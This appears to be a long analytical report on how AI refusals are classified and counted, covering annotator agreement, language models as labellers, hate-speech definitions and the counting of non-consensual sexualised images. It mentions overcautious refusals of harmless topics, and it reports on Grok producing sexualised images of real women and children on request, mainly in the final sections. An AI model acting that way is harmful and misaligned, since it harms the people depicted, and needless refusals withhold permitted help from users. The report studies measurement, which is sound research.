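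Li and colleagues report results for 14 harm categories, from hate to intellectual property, but the category labels came from Llama Guard 3, a guard model, which classifies requests or outputs as safe or harmful. It labelled the prompts before any of the 16 models had answered them, and where it gave several categories, the researchers used the first. The perfect agreement between the two annotators therefore does not show whether people would choose the same harm categories. The 100 replies would also be a small sample for testing this, with an average of only about seven per category.

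### Why reasons overlap and go unstated

von Recum and colleagues began by looking for categories that exclude one another and gave up. If a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image, the model has two good reasons to refuse: the content is forbidden and it can't draw. They argue that for almost any list of categories, someone can write a request that belongs to several at once.

Some categories overlapped by definition. Intellectual property is part of legal compliance, so a refusal to reproduce song lyrics fits both. Racist content belonged under "NSFW", but when a model objected that it could cause psychological harm, annotators often added "information hazards" too. Other distinctions required facts that the annotators didn't have. For example, an annotator may have to guess what was in a company's private training data to tell whether a refusal was due to a gap in that data or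 to missing context.

Many refusals don't include a reason. In the annotation guidelines of von Recum and colleagues, the same reply, "Sorry, I can't help with that", is the example refusal for a request to create a dangerous virus, a request for song lyrics and a request for a sex scene. Each refusal belongs in a different category, but only the prompts distinguish them. The annotator therefore classifies the request, and can only assume that the system refused for the same reason the annotator would have.

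How often refusals come without a reason depends on the model. In the study by Li and colleagues, 23% of non-compliant replies gave no reason, but the share was 92% for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude Opus 4.6, which appealed to ethics 92% of the time. If annotators coded reasons from the replies alone, they would put nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals under "no reason". If they also used the prompts, they would mostly be recording their own judgement for GPT-4o and the model's stated reason for Claude. Neither approach gives a clean comparison between the two providers.

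A model's stated reason for refusing may also be misleading. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, found it hard to separate safety refusals from political censorship, so they reduced each politically sensitive prompt to its topics and asked the model whether it could answer questions about them. If it still refused, they counted that as censorship, since the new question asked for nothing harmful. The inference is imperfect because an overcautious model might also refuse to discuss a violent topic that has nothing to do with politics. But testing which changes to a request stop the refusal probably gives better evidence of its cause than the wording of the refusal does.

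### Replies that are hard to code

The act of refusing is easier to code than the reason, but researchers draw its boundaries in different places.

Partial answers are the hardest to label consistently. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, use "partial refusal" for a reply that does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer, ethical considerations or elements of refusal. One example is an essay on why Canadians shouldn't hold significant roles in tech firms, which opens with a disclaimer that it isn't meant to perpetuate stereotypes. Li and colleagues tell annotators to judge only whether the model delivered the requested output, so under their rule this essay would count as full compliance.

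Two graduate students who were not authors labelled 500 replies for Khorramrouz and Levy, a more demanding test than having authors apply their own codebook. Their raw agreement was 95.8% and their kappa was 0.84, but agreement by class was 97% for refusals, 79% for compliance and only 49% for partial refusals. Overall agreement was high largely because 86% of the replies were plain refusals. Another 9.6% were partial, so the refusal rate in this sample is either 86% or about 96%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

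A model can refuse implicitly by offering a safe substitute. For example, when one user asked how to end their life, a model replied with sympathy and a crisis line without saying that it was declining. Li and colleagues code this as non-compliance, and they found that 39% of non-compliant replies contained some substantive alternative. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of how models behave when they can tell they are being tested, also counts safe alternatives as refusals. The annotator instructions in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also count replies that seem helpful but withhold the core information. Von Recum and colleagues instead treat a reply that fails to deliver without explicitly declining as a malfunction.

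The refusal rate can depend heavily on whether a safe substitute counts as a refusal. In OpenAI's image test, most hate prompts produced a safe picture instead of being blocked. The refusal rate would rise from 11.9% to 99.6% if an annotator treated every one of those pictures as a substitute for what the prompt requested.

Claims of inability are ambiguous too. "I can't create images of real people" could describe a missing skill or a company rule. Li and colleagues count such claims as non-compliance, whereas *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) counts a reply as a non-refusal if it reports that the request is impossible. The second rule makes sense for a question in that paper's sample about the GPS coordinates of Wonderland, but less sense for an example in Li and colleagues' codebook, where a model claimed it couldn't write code and then outlined how to build the malware anyway. In *There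 Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three authors labelled replies to 450 prompts, and each pair agreed on 90% to 95% of the replies. The ambiguous replies included clarifying questions and claims of inability followed by partial help.

Li and colleagues leave filter errors, where the user gets no reply from the model, out of their taxonomy, although they call them perhaps the bluntest refusals possible. These errors make up only 2% of the results, but they are unevenly spread. GPT-4o wrote refusals to 157 of the 200 prompts and Grok 4.20 to 141, so Grok looks more permissive. But filters blocked another 19 of Grok's prompts and none of GPT-4o's. Counting those as refusals brings Grok's total to 160, compared with GPT-4o's 157. If partial compliance counts as well, the totals are 163 and 164, and the original gap of 16 shrinks to 1.

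Providers may also record a refusal when a filter stops a reply that the user has already partly received. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, the company's classifiers can stop a reply midway and return the stop reason "refusal". The refusal record in Anthropic's software kit has fields for the policy category that triggered the refusal and for an optional explanation.

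### Language models as annotators

When a model refuses in its own words, an annotator still has to label the refusal, and that annotator is usually another language model. Researchers give it a prompt containing the codebook and worked examples, and have it label each request and reply. They then test it by measuring how often it agrees with labels people have already assigned. Li and colleagues used a prompt of about 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) plus 25 examples, none of them from the 100 test replies. GPT-5.5 matched the human labels for 95 of 100 acts and 72 of 77 rationales, with kappas of 0.857 and 0.860. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.3 using the same 100 replies.

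In the 2024 study, the best language model that von Recum and colleagues prompted matched the human majority on only 52% of refusals. Models have improved since then, but this comparison can't show by how much, because the older task had four times as many categories and its human annotators disagreed with one another.

Agreement can again be good overall but weak on particular questions or cases. GPT-5.5's kappa with people was only 0.61 on whether a refusal contained a substantive alternative, although the two human annotators reached 0.96 with each other. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a model and a person rated refusals from 1 to 5. On one quality, their ratings differed by an average of 0.26 points when the person chose 1 or 5, and by 1.26 when the person chose a score in between. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026)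 tested models as judges of replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their kappa with the human consensus ranged from 0.34 to 0.97, depending on the criterion.

Some studies have several models vote, which helps if the models make different mistakes but can make matters worse if they make the same ones. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* compared a panel of three guard models with three of the paper's authors on 50 replies. The panel found 25 refusals and the human majority found 20. The panel's only errors were five replies it wrongly called refusals, and the three people had split two to one on each. WildGuard, one of the guard models, matched the human majority on 96% of replies by itself, compared with 90% for the panel. It was right on three of the panel's five errors, but the other two models outvoted it. The jury in the psychosis study also did no better than its best member, with a kappa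 of 0.74 compared with 0.75.

Models may agree on a wrong label because they share training data. von Recum and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini agreed strongly with each other about refusal categories, and suggest that similar training data gave them similar biases. Using models from different companies should help, but those companies train on much of the same public text. Yadav and colleagues compared three models from different companies by how often each matched the majority vote of all three, so a model that repeated the others' errors would score well.

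*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* shows that two models can agree on labels that native speakers dispute. Two models from different companies labelled 7,200 replies in six languages, with a kappa of at least 0.86 in every language. Native speakers then reviewed 320 of the first model's labels in each Indian language. Their agreement with the model was 0.56 in Telugu and at least 0.85 in the others, a gap that comparing the two models could not have revealed. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 Telugu disagreements, so the problem was probably with those prompts more than with the language.

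Models used as annotators sometimes refuse to label items. When Li and colleagues repeated their test with Claude Opus 4.8, the provider's filters blocked five of the 100 items. Those five involved malware, the release of toxic gas and an attack by armed drones. von Recum and colleagues couldn't evaluate OpenAI's o1 as an annotator because it so often refused to classify refusals. The missing labels won't be random, because a filter is most likely to block the most dangerous requests. A provider that drops unlabelled items from its statistics would undercount refusals in its most serious categories.

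## Hate content: where annotators and models disagree

Hate is a good harm category to examine first because researchers have measured agreement about it for roughly a decade, although mostly on social media posts rather than refused requests.

### Four questions inside one label

To decide whether something is hate, an annotator has to determine at least which groups the definition protects, what counts as an attack on them, whether the author's intent matters, and whether quoting hateful words counts as using them.

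Definitions of hate speech differ most visibly in which groups they protect. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) collects several definitions. One research team's list of protected characteristics includes age, pregnancy and familial status. Facebook's list leaves those out but includes caste and serious disease. Another team's definition covers any group, and its example is "all poor people are stupid". Even datasets in the same language differ. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) describes one German dataset that counts attacks on people for their political attitudes as hate speech and another that includes poor people as a protected group.

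Some definitions of hate speech require a direct attack or incitement to violence, while others include insults or negative generalisations. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) describe the statement "the refugees will live off our money" as a generalisation and maybe unfair, but find it unclear whether it is hate speech.

Definitions of hate that depend on intent are hard to apply because annotators can rarely see intent. One codebook quoted in *To Jev or Not?* (2026) treats hate as intentional, with a note that intent can be hard to infer. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), which breaks the judgement into a checklist, practical definitions rely instead on whether readers would reasonably take the text to endorse hostility and on its likely effect on the targeted group. For quotation and satire, the checklist has a separate question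 about whether the speaker is advocating the hateful message or reporting, condemning or mocking it.

### Four hard requests

A history teacher might ask for a classroom poster that reproduces a segregation-era sign, including its slur. The sign attacked a protected group, but the teacher is only quoting it. An annotator using the checklist would probably not label the poster as hate. Ross and colleagues cite an older guideline that counts a tweet as hate if it "uses a sexist or racial slur", and an annotator using that rule could easily label the poster as hate.

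Another user wants a speech by a fictional bigot, written to make the bigot look ridiculous. This is satire rather than hate if the category depends on the user's purpose. The answer is less clear if it depends on the likely effect, because anyone could copy the speech and post it without the satirical context.

A third user, who says he is gay, wants a birthday banner that greets his friends with an anti-gay slur. This is reclaimed speech, in which members of a group use a slur against them with pride or affection. The label depends on whether the user is gay, which the annotator can't check.

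Annotators from the targeted group also disagree about such cases. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had members of the targeted group annotate 100 posts for each of three slurs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for the anti-Black slur and 0.21 for the slur against women. The annotators had no training, and many posts gave little context. But even when the researchers told them to assume that the author belonged to the group, alpha for whether to report the post as hate speech was only 0.18.

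The last user wants a poem that calls all lawyers parasites. The request is clearly an attack and doesn't quote anyone else, so the only question is whether lawyers are a protected group. Under most definitions they aren't, and under one definition in *To Jev or Not?*, abuse without a protected target is not hate. But Kamimura's draft format describes HATE_CONTENT only as "Discriminatory content", so an annotator could argue for either HATE_CONTENT or OTHER.

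### How often people agree

Ross and colleagues ran one of the early reliability studies, during the European refugee crisis. They collected German tweets from early 2016 and kept 541 that made sense on their own. Six researchers who knew the published definitions judged the tweets, two per tweet, but alpha was only 0.38.

They then asked 56 people whether each of 20 of these tweets was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was. Twitter's definition of hateful conduct appeared above every tweet for 25 participants, while the other 31 saw no definition. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every group and question, far below even Krippendorff's lower limit.

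Showing people Twitter's definition did not consistently improve agreement. They called 33% of the tweets hate speech with the definition and 40% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they wanted to ban 33% of the tweets with the definition and 18% without it. People who saw the definition gave the same answer about hate and about banning 96% of the time, so they seem to have partly adopted Twitter's rule as their own opinion. This is weak evidence against written definitions in general, because the study was small and Twitter's definition was only two sentences long.

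Longer instructions and training probably reduce disagreement between annotators, but not enough to remove it. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) hired 36 native or near-native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. Three people labeled each tweet as hate, offensive or neutral, using a codebook that followed Twitter's policy. If they missed test items hidden in a batch, they had to redo the batch. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.50 overall, and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

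Only about 0.3% of the tweets were hateful, so this kappa mostly reflects how well people separated offensive tweets from neutral ones and is only weak evidence of how well they agreed on hate. The first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hate and corrected the label where necessary. This review makes the final count more consistent, but it doesn't show that a different reviewer would arrive at the same count.

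Agreement was higher for adult content than for hate content, and lower for scams. On a subset of the tweets, average kappa across the eight languages was 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams.

*Explain the Flag* (2026) had annotators relabel existing datasets in three languages. Their agreement with one another, measured by alpha, was 0.54 for English, 0.65 for Greek and 0.74 for French. Their agreement with the datasets' original labels was generally low, and it was especially low for French, even though they agreed with one another most in that language. The paper attributes the low agreement to different definitions.

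Annotators can reach higher agreement when they coordinate closely. In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), annotators from different language groups labelled the same 510 tweets in English translation and reached a kappa of 0.79. They had shared guidelines, cultural training and discussions, which annotators at separate companies normally wouldn't have.

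### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

Software will label most refusals, so disagreement between systems matters at least as much as disagreement between people. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Google's Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text is.

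The dataset contained about 1.3 million sentences generated from templates. A hateful sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and one of 55 hostile phrases, such as "are a plague on society". Most also included an incitement, ranging from a call to protest to a call for extermination. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, so any difference between groups had to come from the group's name. The remaining sentences were positive or neutral.

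Mistral's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 from Mistral Large, 0.57 from GPT-4o and 0.51 from Perspective. The other three systems' averages fell between those of Mistral Large and GPT-4o. Mistral's service scored nearly every sentence close to the maximum, while the scores from OpenAI's service varied widely.

The systems differed most about groups that hate definitions often leave out:

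| Kind of group | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.557 | 0.311 |
| Interest group | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| Class | 0.576 | 0.296 |
| Age | 0.599 | 0.288 |
| Ideology | 0.557 | 0.280 |
| Migration | 0.686 | 0.270 |
| Disability | 0.719 | 0.252 |
| Occupation | 0.696 | 0.251 |
| Religion | 0.737 | 0.246 |
| Race | 0.786 | 0.231 |
| Gender | 0.769 | 0.223 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 | 0.194 |

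For sentences about "woke people", the average was 0.94 from Mistral's service and 0.42 from OpenAI's. For Christians, the averages ranged from 0.59 (GPT-4o and Perspective) to 0.97 (Mistral's service). The systems were closest on some of the worst slurs, but the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

These averages are hard to interpret because the scores don't all measure the same thing. The moderation services return a confidence that a text is hateful, while the language models rated its severity from 1 to 10. A language model could therefore flag a clearly but mildly hateful sentence and still give it a low score. The yes-or-no verdicts matter more for counting refusals.

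Those verdicts were inconsistent too. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything that scored above 0.40, and Mistral's appeared to flag anything above about 0.63. For the language models, the cut-off depended on the group. Mistral Large flagged sentences about Christians that scored around 0.4 or higher, but its cut-off for slurs against Black people was above 0.6.

The positive sentences tested whether a slur is enough to make a sentence hateful. When a sentence praised people but called them by an anti-Black slur, average scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 for Claude and from 0.02 to 0.14 for OpenAI's service, depending on the slur. The two systems might well label the history teacher's poster differently.

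Each language model was nevertheless very consistent across prompts. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts, some with a definition of hate speech, on 1,000 sentences, and alpha within each model was above 0.9. The models still disagreed substantially with one another, so a provider that tested only its own model would not see the disagreement.

The study has no human labels, so it can't show which system was right. Its template sentences also lack the context and coded language of real posts, and Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* describes follow-up work that compares the systems with human perceptions.

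*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) did use human labels, so its results show how such differences affect a total. One test used 7,800 sentences about minority groups, half of them toxic, mostly without slurs. Perspective missed 75% of the toxic sentences and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Google's separate text moderation service missed 36% and wrongly flagged 39%. At these rates, Perspective would flag about 1,000 sentences as toxic and Google's service about 4,000. The true number was 3,900, so the second total is almost correct even though more than a third of the service's labels were wrong. Part of the gap between the two services comes from where the researchers set the cut-off, and a provider could choose a different one.

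### Do newer models agree better?

Newer versions have since replaced the language models that Fasching and Lelkes tested, and current models seem to agree quite well on simple sentences. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a published set of test sentences. Each model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) was above 95%, so any two must agree on at least about nine sentences in ten.

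The remaining errors varied with the group being targeted. The researchers filled each of 421 templates with seven different groups. Changing only the group changed Hy4 Preview's verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates, compared with 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than it missed the same sentences about other groups, and for DeepSeek Flash the gap was 4.4 points. The models' explanations also varied with the group. Hy4 tended to describe sentences like "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same words an attack on a group when the target was, for example, trans people.

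Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition to the prompt. The gap for women didn't close, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. One model also began to miss hate against immigrants, whom the definition doesn't list. Adding a definition can therefore change a model's labels without making them follow it.

Reclaimed slurs are much harder for models. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran eight language models and moderation systems, plus Perspective, on the 300 posts from *IYKYK*. Kappa with the annotators' majority label was between −0.10 and 0.30. WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The annotators agreed so little that the majority label is unreliable, so even a very good system might have had a low kappa. Another limitation is that most of the systems were about two years old.

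Explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved some models' labels and made others' worse. They had a clearer effect on the models' explanations, which repeated words from the definitions regardless of the label. When the researchers told ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, that reclaimed language is allowed, its average hate score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It made fewer mistakes overall, mainly because it had been flagging too many posts.

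Another difficulty with ordinary posts is that hate is so rare among them. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 could catch most hateful tweets only by wrongly flagging a great many others. The older classifiers they tested often mistook offensive language for hate, or a quotation for the author's own view.

### Annotators' backgrounds

Some disagreement comes from who the annotators are. The best recent evidence covers the safety of AI-generated images in general, not just hate. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Their dataset, DIVE, has about 32 ratings for each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs. Overall reliability was 0.24, lower than it would be for ordinary images because the researchers picked pairs that earlier raters had disagreed on.

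Differences between groups were real but modest. In a randomly chosen pair of a woman and a man, the woman had a 55% chance of finding an image more harmful to herself, where 50% would mean no difference. The equivalent figure for Black and White raters was 57%. Differences between generations were tiny. Young Black raters stood out most, agreeing with one another about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else. For most other groups the ratio was close to 1, so people with the same background disagreed with one another nearly as much as with outsiders.

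Small differences between groups of raters can still change labels. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that one group would probably call unsafe and everyone else would call safe. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 "bias" images, a type that included hate, that panels of other raters passed. Two providers that give annotators identical instructions could therefore report somewhat different numbers if they recruit in different countries.

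Raters trained in a safety policy flagged 24% of the 1,000 pairs as unsafe, and two guard models flagged 25% and 34%. All three flagged the same pair in only 9% of cases. They also missed many bias cases that the diverse raters considered harmful.

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 comments from the same raters. Many raters judged things the instructions didn't ask about. Some found a distorted face disturbing and treated it as harm, while others saw a technical glitch. Although the task was to judge the image, people often judged the prompt separately, as in "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." This matters for refusals because a prompt filter and an image filter may apply the same category to different things.

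The comments also suggest that nudity tends to draw raters' attention away from other concerns. For a picture of a secretary sitting on a table, 19 raters chose "sexual" and 18 chose "stereotype". If the provider keeps only the most common label, this picture is labeled sexual by one vote.

### One count or a distribution

Several of these researchers argue that disagreement among annotators is informative and that averaging it away does harm. Chance and colleagues call it a defining feature of how people interpret reclaimed language. Rastogi and colleagues warn that reducing subjective ratings to a single "ground truth" often hides valid interpretations. For example, if a quarter of annotators find an image hateful, and most of that quarter belong to the group it depicts, a majority vote records only that the image is not hateful.

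The reply is that a count needs one stated rule. The provider has already refused the request, and the reader wants to know how many refusals fell under a published definition, not how many people felt offended. Tonneau and colleagues took this approach when they told annotators to apply Twitter's policy instead of their own views. Some disagreement is also error, as when an annotator overlooks a slur, and there is little reason to preserve that. I find this reply convincing for the headline figure, but it doesn't justify discarding the individual labels.

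A provider could publish both the majority result and the full distribution of votes. Suppose three annotators judge 1,000 of provider A's refusals. At least one of them calls 120 refusals hate, at least two call 70 hate, and all three agree on 40. For provider B, the numbers are 100, 80 and 65. A majority rule would show slightly more hate at B. The full distribution shows that B has many more clear cases and A has more doubtful ones, and that the ranking reverses if a single vote is enough. Tonneau and colleagues ran a similar check on their scam labels and found that Twitter removed scams far more often than neutral tweets, whether one, two or three votes were required to label a tweet a scam.

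Distributions can be reproducible even when individual labels aren't. In the study by Ross and colleagues, the share of people who called each tweet hate speech was very similar with and without the definition, with a correlation of 0.9. A standard formula for averaged ratings gives about the same result. If single annotators have a reliability of r, the average of k annotators has a reliability of roughly

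kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If the average correlation between two annotators' ratings is 0.2, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of their averaged ratings at 0.88 for thirty annotators and 0.43 for three. Thirty people can't read every refusal, but they could read a random sample of a few hundred.

The provider would have to say who the annotators were, because a different pool could give a different distribution. Running one language model thirty times would be much cheaper, but its answers would be nearly all the same, even on requests that people disagree about.

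## Non-consensual imagery: a category that depends on consent

An annotator may need to know who the user is to label a reclaimed slur. An intimate picture of somebody else is harder to label because the annotator needs to know what that person agreed to, and that person usually isn't part of the conversation.

Most definitions of non-consensual imagery require that the picture shows a real, identifiable person, that it is intimate or sexualised, and that the person didn't consent to it. If the person is invented or has consented, the picture is ordinary adult sexual content. If the person is real but the picture isn't intimate, it is at most a deepfake. If the person is a child, consent is irrelevant and the picture belongs in the category for sexualised minors.

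Researchers also disagree about which acts the term covers. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use NCII for creating such images, distributing them, and threatening to do either for money. They note that others use it for creation alone. A chatbot's refusal to write a blackmail note about such a picture would count only under the wider definition.

### What the annotator can see

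When a filter stops a request before generation, the annotator has only the wording and any photograph the user uploaded. For the pin-up poster, the annotator has a holiday photo and the user's statement that the woman is a friend. Neither shows whether she agreed to the poster.

A name can identify the person, but not show whether they consented. An uploaded photograph might show the user, the user's partner or a stranger. The wording of the request helps a little more, because people tend to write "me" about themselves and "her" about someone else.

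Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, used this clue in a study of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. They identified 1,526 public conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok produced it. Users presented themselves as the person in the picture in 57 of these conversations and referred to someone else in the other 1,469. The researchers call this only a proxy, since someone described as "her" may have agreed and someone who writes "me" may be lying.

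On X, another clue is whose post the request replies to. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok, whether or not they asked for an image, were to someone else's post. If the photograph came from that post, the person asking for the edit probably wasn't the person in it. This clue isn't available in a private chatbot, where the same user uploads the photo and asks for the edit.

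Uncertainty about consent had little effect on the count by Fontana and colleagues. The 1,526 conversations they counted were 3.05% of those they could analyse, and leaving out the 57 first-person requests lowers the share to 2.94%. The effect is small only because they presumed that third-person requests lacked consent. A provider that required evidence of non-consent, such as a user writing that the woman had objected, might count very few conversations. The choice of presumption probably matters more for private chatbots, where I expect more people to upload pictures of themselves. Providers could avoid some of the difficulty by recording observable features of the request, such as whether it includes a photograph of a real person.

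### How current laws define it

Laws already define this category, but their definitions differ on every part of it. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. An EU ban on AI systems that produce such images has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) quotes the ban's wording.

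The EU has also addressed individual offenders, through a directive on violence against women that sets out what member states must make criminal. AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) quotes the proposal for this directive.

| | Take It Down Act | EU ban on AI systems | Proposed EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly publishing an image online | Marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that makes such images | Making an image and then giving many users access to it |
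| Person | Identifiable by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature | An identifiable natural person | Another person |
| Content | Nudity or sexually explicit conduct, as an earlier statute defines them | Intimate parts or sexually explicit activities | Sexual activities |
| Realism | A reasonable person couldn't tell a fake from an authentic picture | Realistic | The person appears to be taking part |
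| Consent | Affirmative, conscious and voluntary | Freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit | Absence of consent, without further detail in the quoted article |

None of these rules fits a refused request. The Take It Down Act concerns publication, and a refusal leaves nothing to publish. For fakes of adults, the Act also requires that publication was intended to cause harm or caused it, and an annotator can't judge the harm done by an image that was never made.

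The EU ban applies to systems rather than individual pictures. According to the summary in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, it covers systems marketed for creating non-consensual imagery, systems marketed without reasonable safety measures, and deployers who use a system to create such imagery. A refusal may be evidence that a safety measure exists, but the ban has no rule for classifying refusals.

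A provider could still use one of these definitions for its labels, but its choice would affect the count. The American law requires a fake to be "indistinguishable" from a photograph, so it wouldn't cover the pin-up poster, which is a drawing. The poster probably isn't "realistic" enough for the EU ban either. It also shows swimwear, and a bikini picture would usually fall outside the American definition, which requires nudity or explicit conduct. Whether the EU ban covers such a picture may depend on whether "intimate parts" can include covered ones. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

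AI Forensics argues that legal definitions centred on sexually explicit content are too narrow and should also cover pictures that put women in bikinis or remove a Muslim woman's hijab. This is a good argument about harm, since people can feel violated by a picture that shows no nudity. But the broader definition also makes the annotator's job harder, because the same picture of uncovered hair may be intimate for one woman and ordinary for another.

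The laws also require consent to different things. Suppose a woman agrees to let her boyfriend generate a nude picture of her, and he later posts it. The Take It Down Act treats consent to creating a picture as separate from consent to publishing it, so posting it could be a crime. The EU ban requires consent to generating the picture, which she gave.

Within the United States, state laws add more definitions. Ding and colleagues count almost 50 of these laws, which offer varying degrees of protection. Several make it a crime to create intimate images with AI but don't make clear whether the "creator" is the user, the app or the company that built the model.

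### Who counted the Grok images

The public counts of Grok's images show how much these definitions matter. In late December 2025, users on X began asking Grok to sexualize photographs of real women and children, and it posted the results publicly. Several groups then tried to count these images.

Bouchaud collected 20,000 of Grok's images without filtering for content and had a Google model describe the people in them. For the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used one model to find images of women and another to classify those images as sexual or not. The article links to OpenAI's moderation guide, so the second model was apparently the OpenAI classifier described earlier. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate, classified a random sample of images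 with the help of AI.

| Who counted | Images or conversations | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
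| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 | 19 February to 27 March | A user explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person, and Grok complied | 3.05% |

Conger and colleagues estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. CCDH estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in eleven days were sexualised images of men, women or children. The longer period explains little of the gap, because it added only about 0.2 million images of any kind.

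Counting only women explains more of the gap. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women. If the same was true of CCDH's sexualised images, counting only women would lower its share from 65% to about 53%. That is still 12 percentage points above the Times's 41%, which its reporters meant to be conservative. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the samples and in what each group's models classified as sexual. Applying the 81% to Bouchaud's figure gives 43%, which is close to the Times's.

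None of these three figures is a count of non-consensual images. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH didn't analyse the prompts or the original pictures. CCDH therefore couldn't tell which images were edits, whether the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people in them had consented. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) nevertheless describes about 3 million "non-consensual" images. That description may be right for most of them.

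A much lower figure also circulated in January. The detection company Copyleaks, quoted in Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image per minute on 31 December, while CCDH's total works out at about 190 sexualised images per minute. The two rates are hardly comparable, because Copyleaks counted only images in the stream it observed and called its estimate conservative.

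The 3.05% from Fontana and colleagues is low partly because their definition was strict. But they also collected their data after X had restricted the feature, so comparing it with the earlier 65% would mix a change in Grok's behaviour with a change in definition. AI Forensics gives a better comparison over time, with the share of images showing minimal attire falling from around half in late December to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. This is fairly good evidence that something changed on X, although the restrictions also changed who could ask for images.

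The number of requests also doesn't show how many people made them. Fontana and colleagues found that 839 users accounted for their 1,526 cases, and that the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. A refusal count would have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree, because users who are refused can try again.

### The company's account

On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. About a week later, it said it would no longer let anyone use that account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues report that X also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. Elon Musk, whose company owns both X and Grok, said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok".

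Grok's developer, formerly xAI, is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the company later said explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It also said it strengthened its safeguards soon after "bad actors" began to abuse the tool. Virginia and Oregon dispute this account in lawsuits filed on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that the safeguards were deliberately weak and that X misled the public about its January changes.

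The company and its critics seem to contradict each other partly because they use different words. Musk denied knowing of *naked* children, whereas CCDH's count included children in bikinis, so both statements could be true. Similarly, a company could honestly report very few "explicit" images while an outsider counted many "sexualised" ones.

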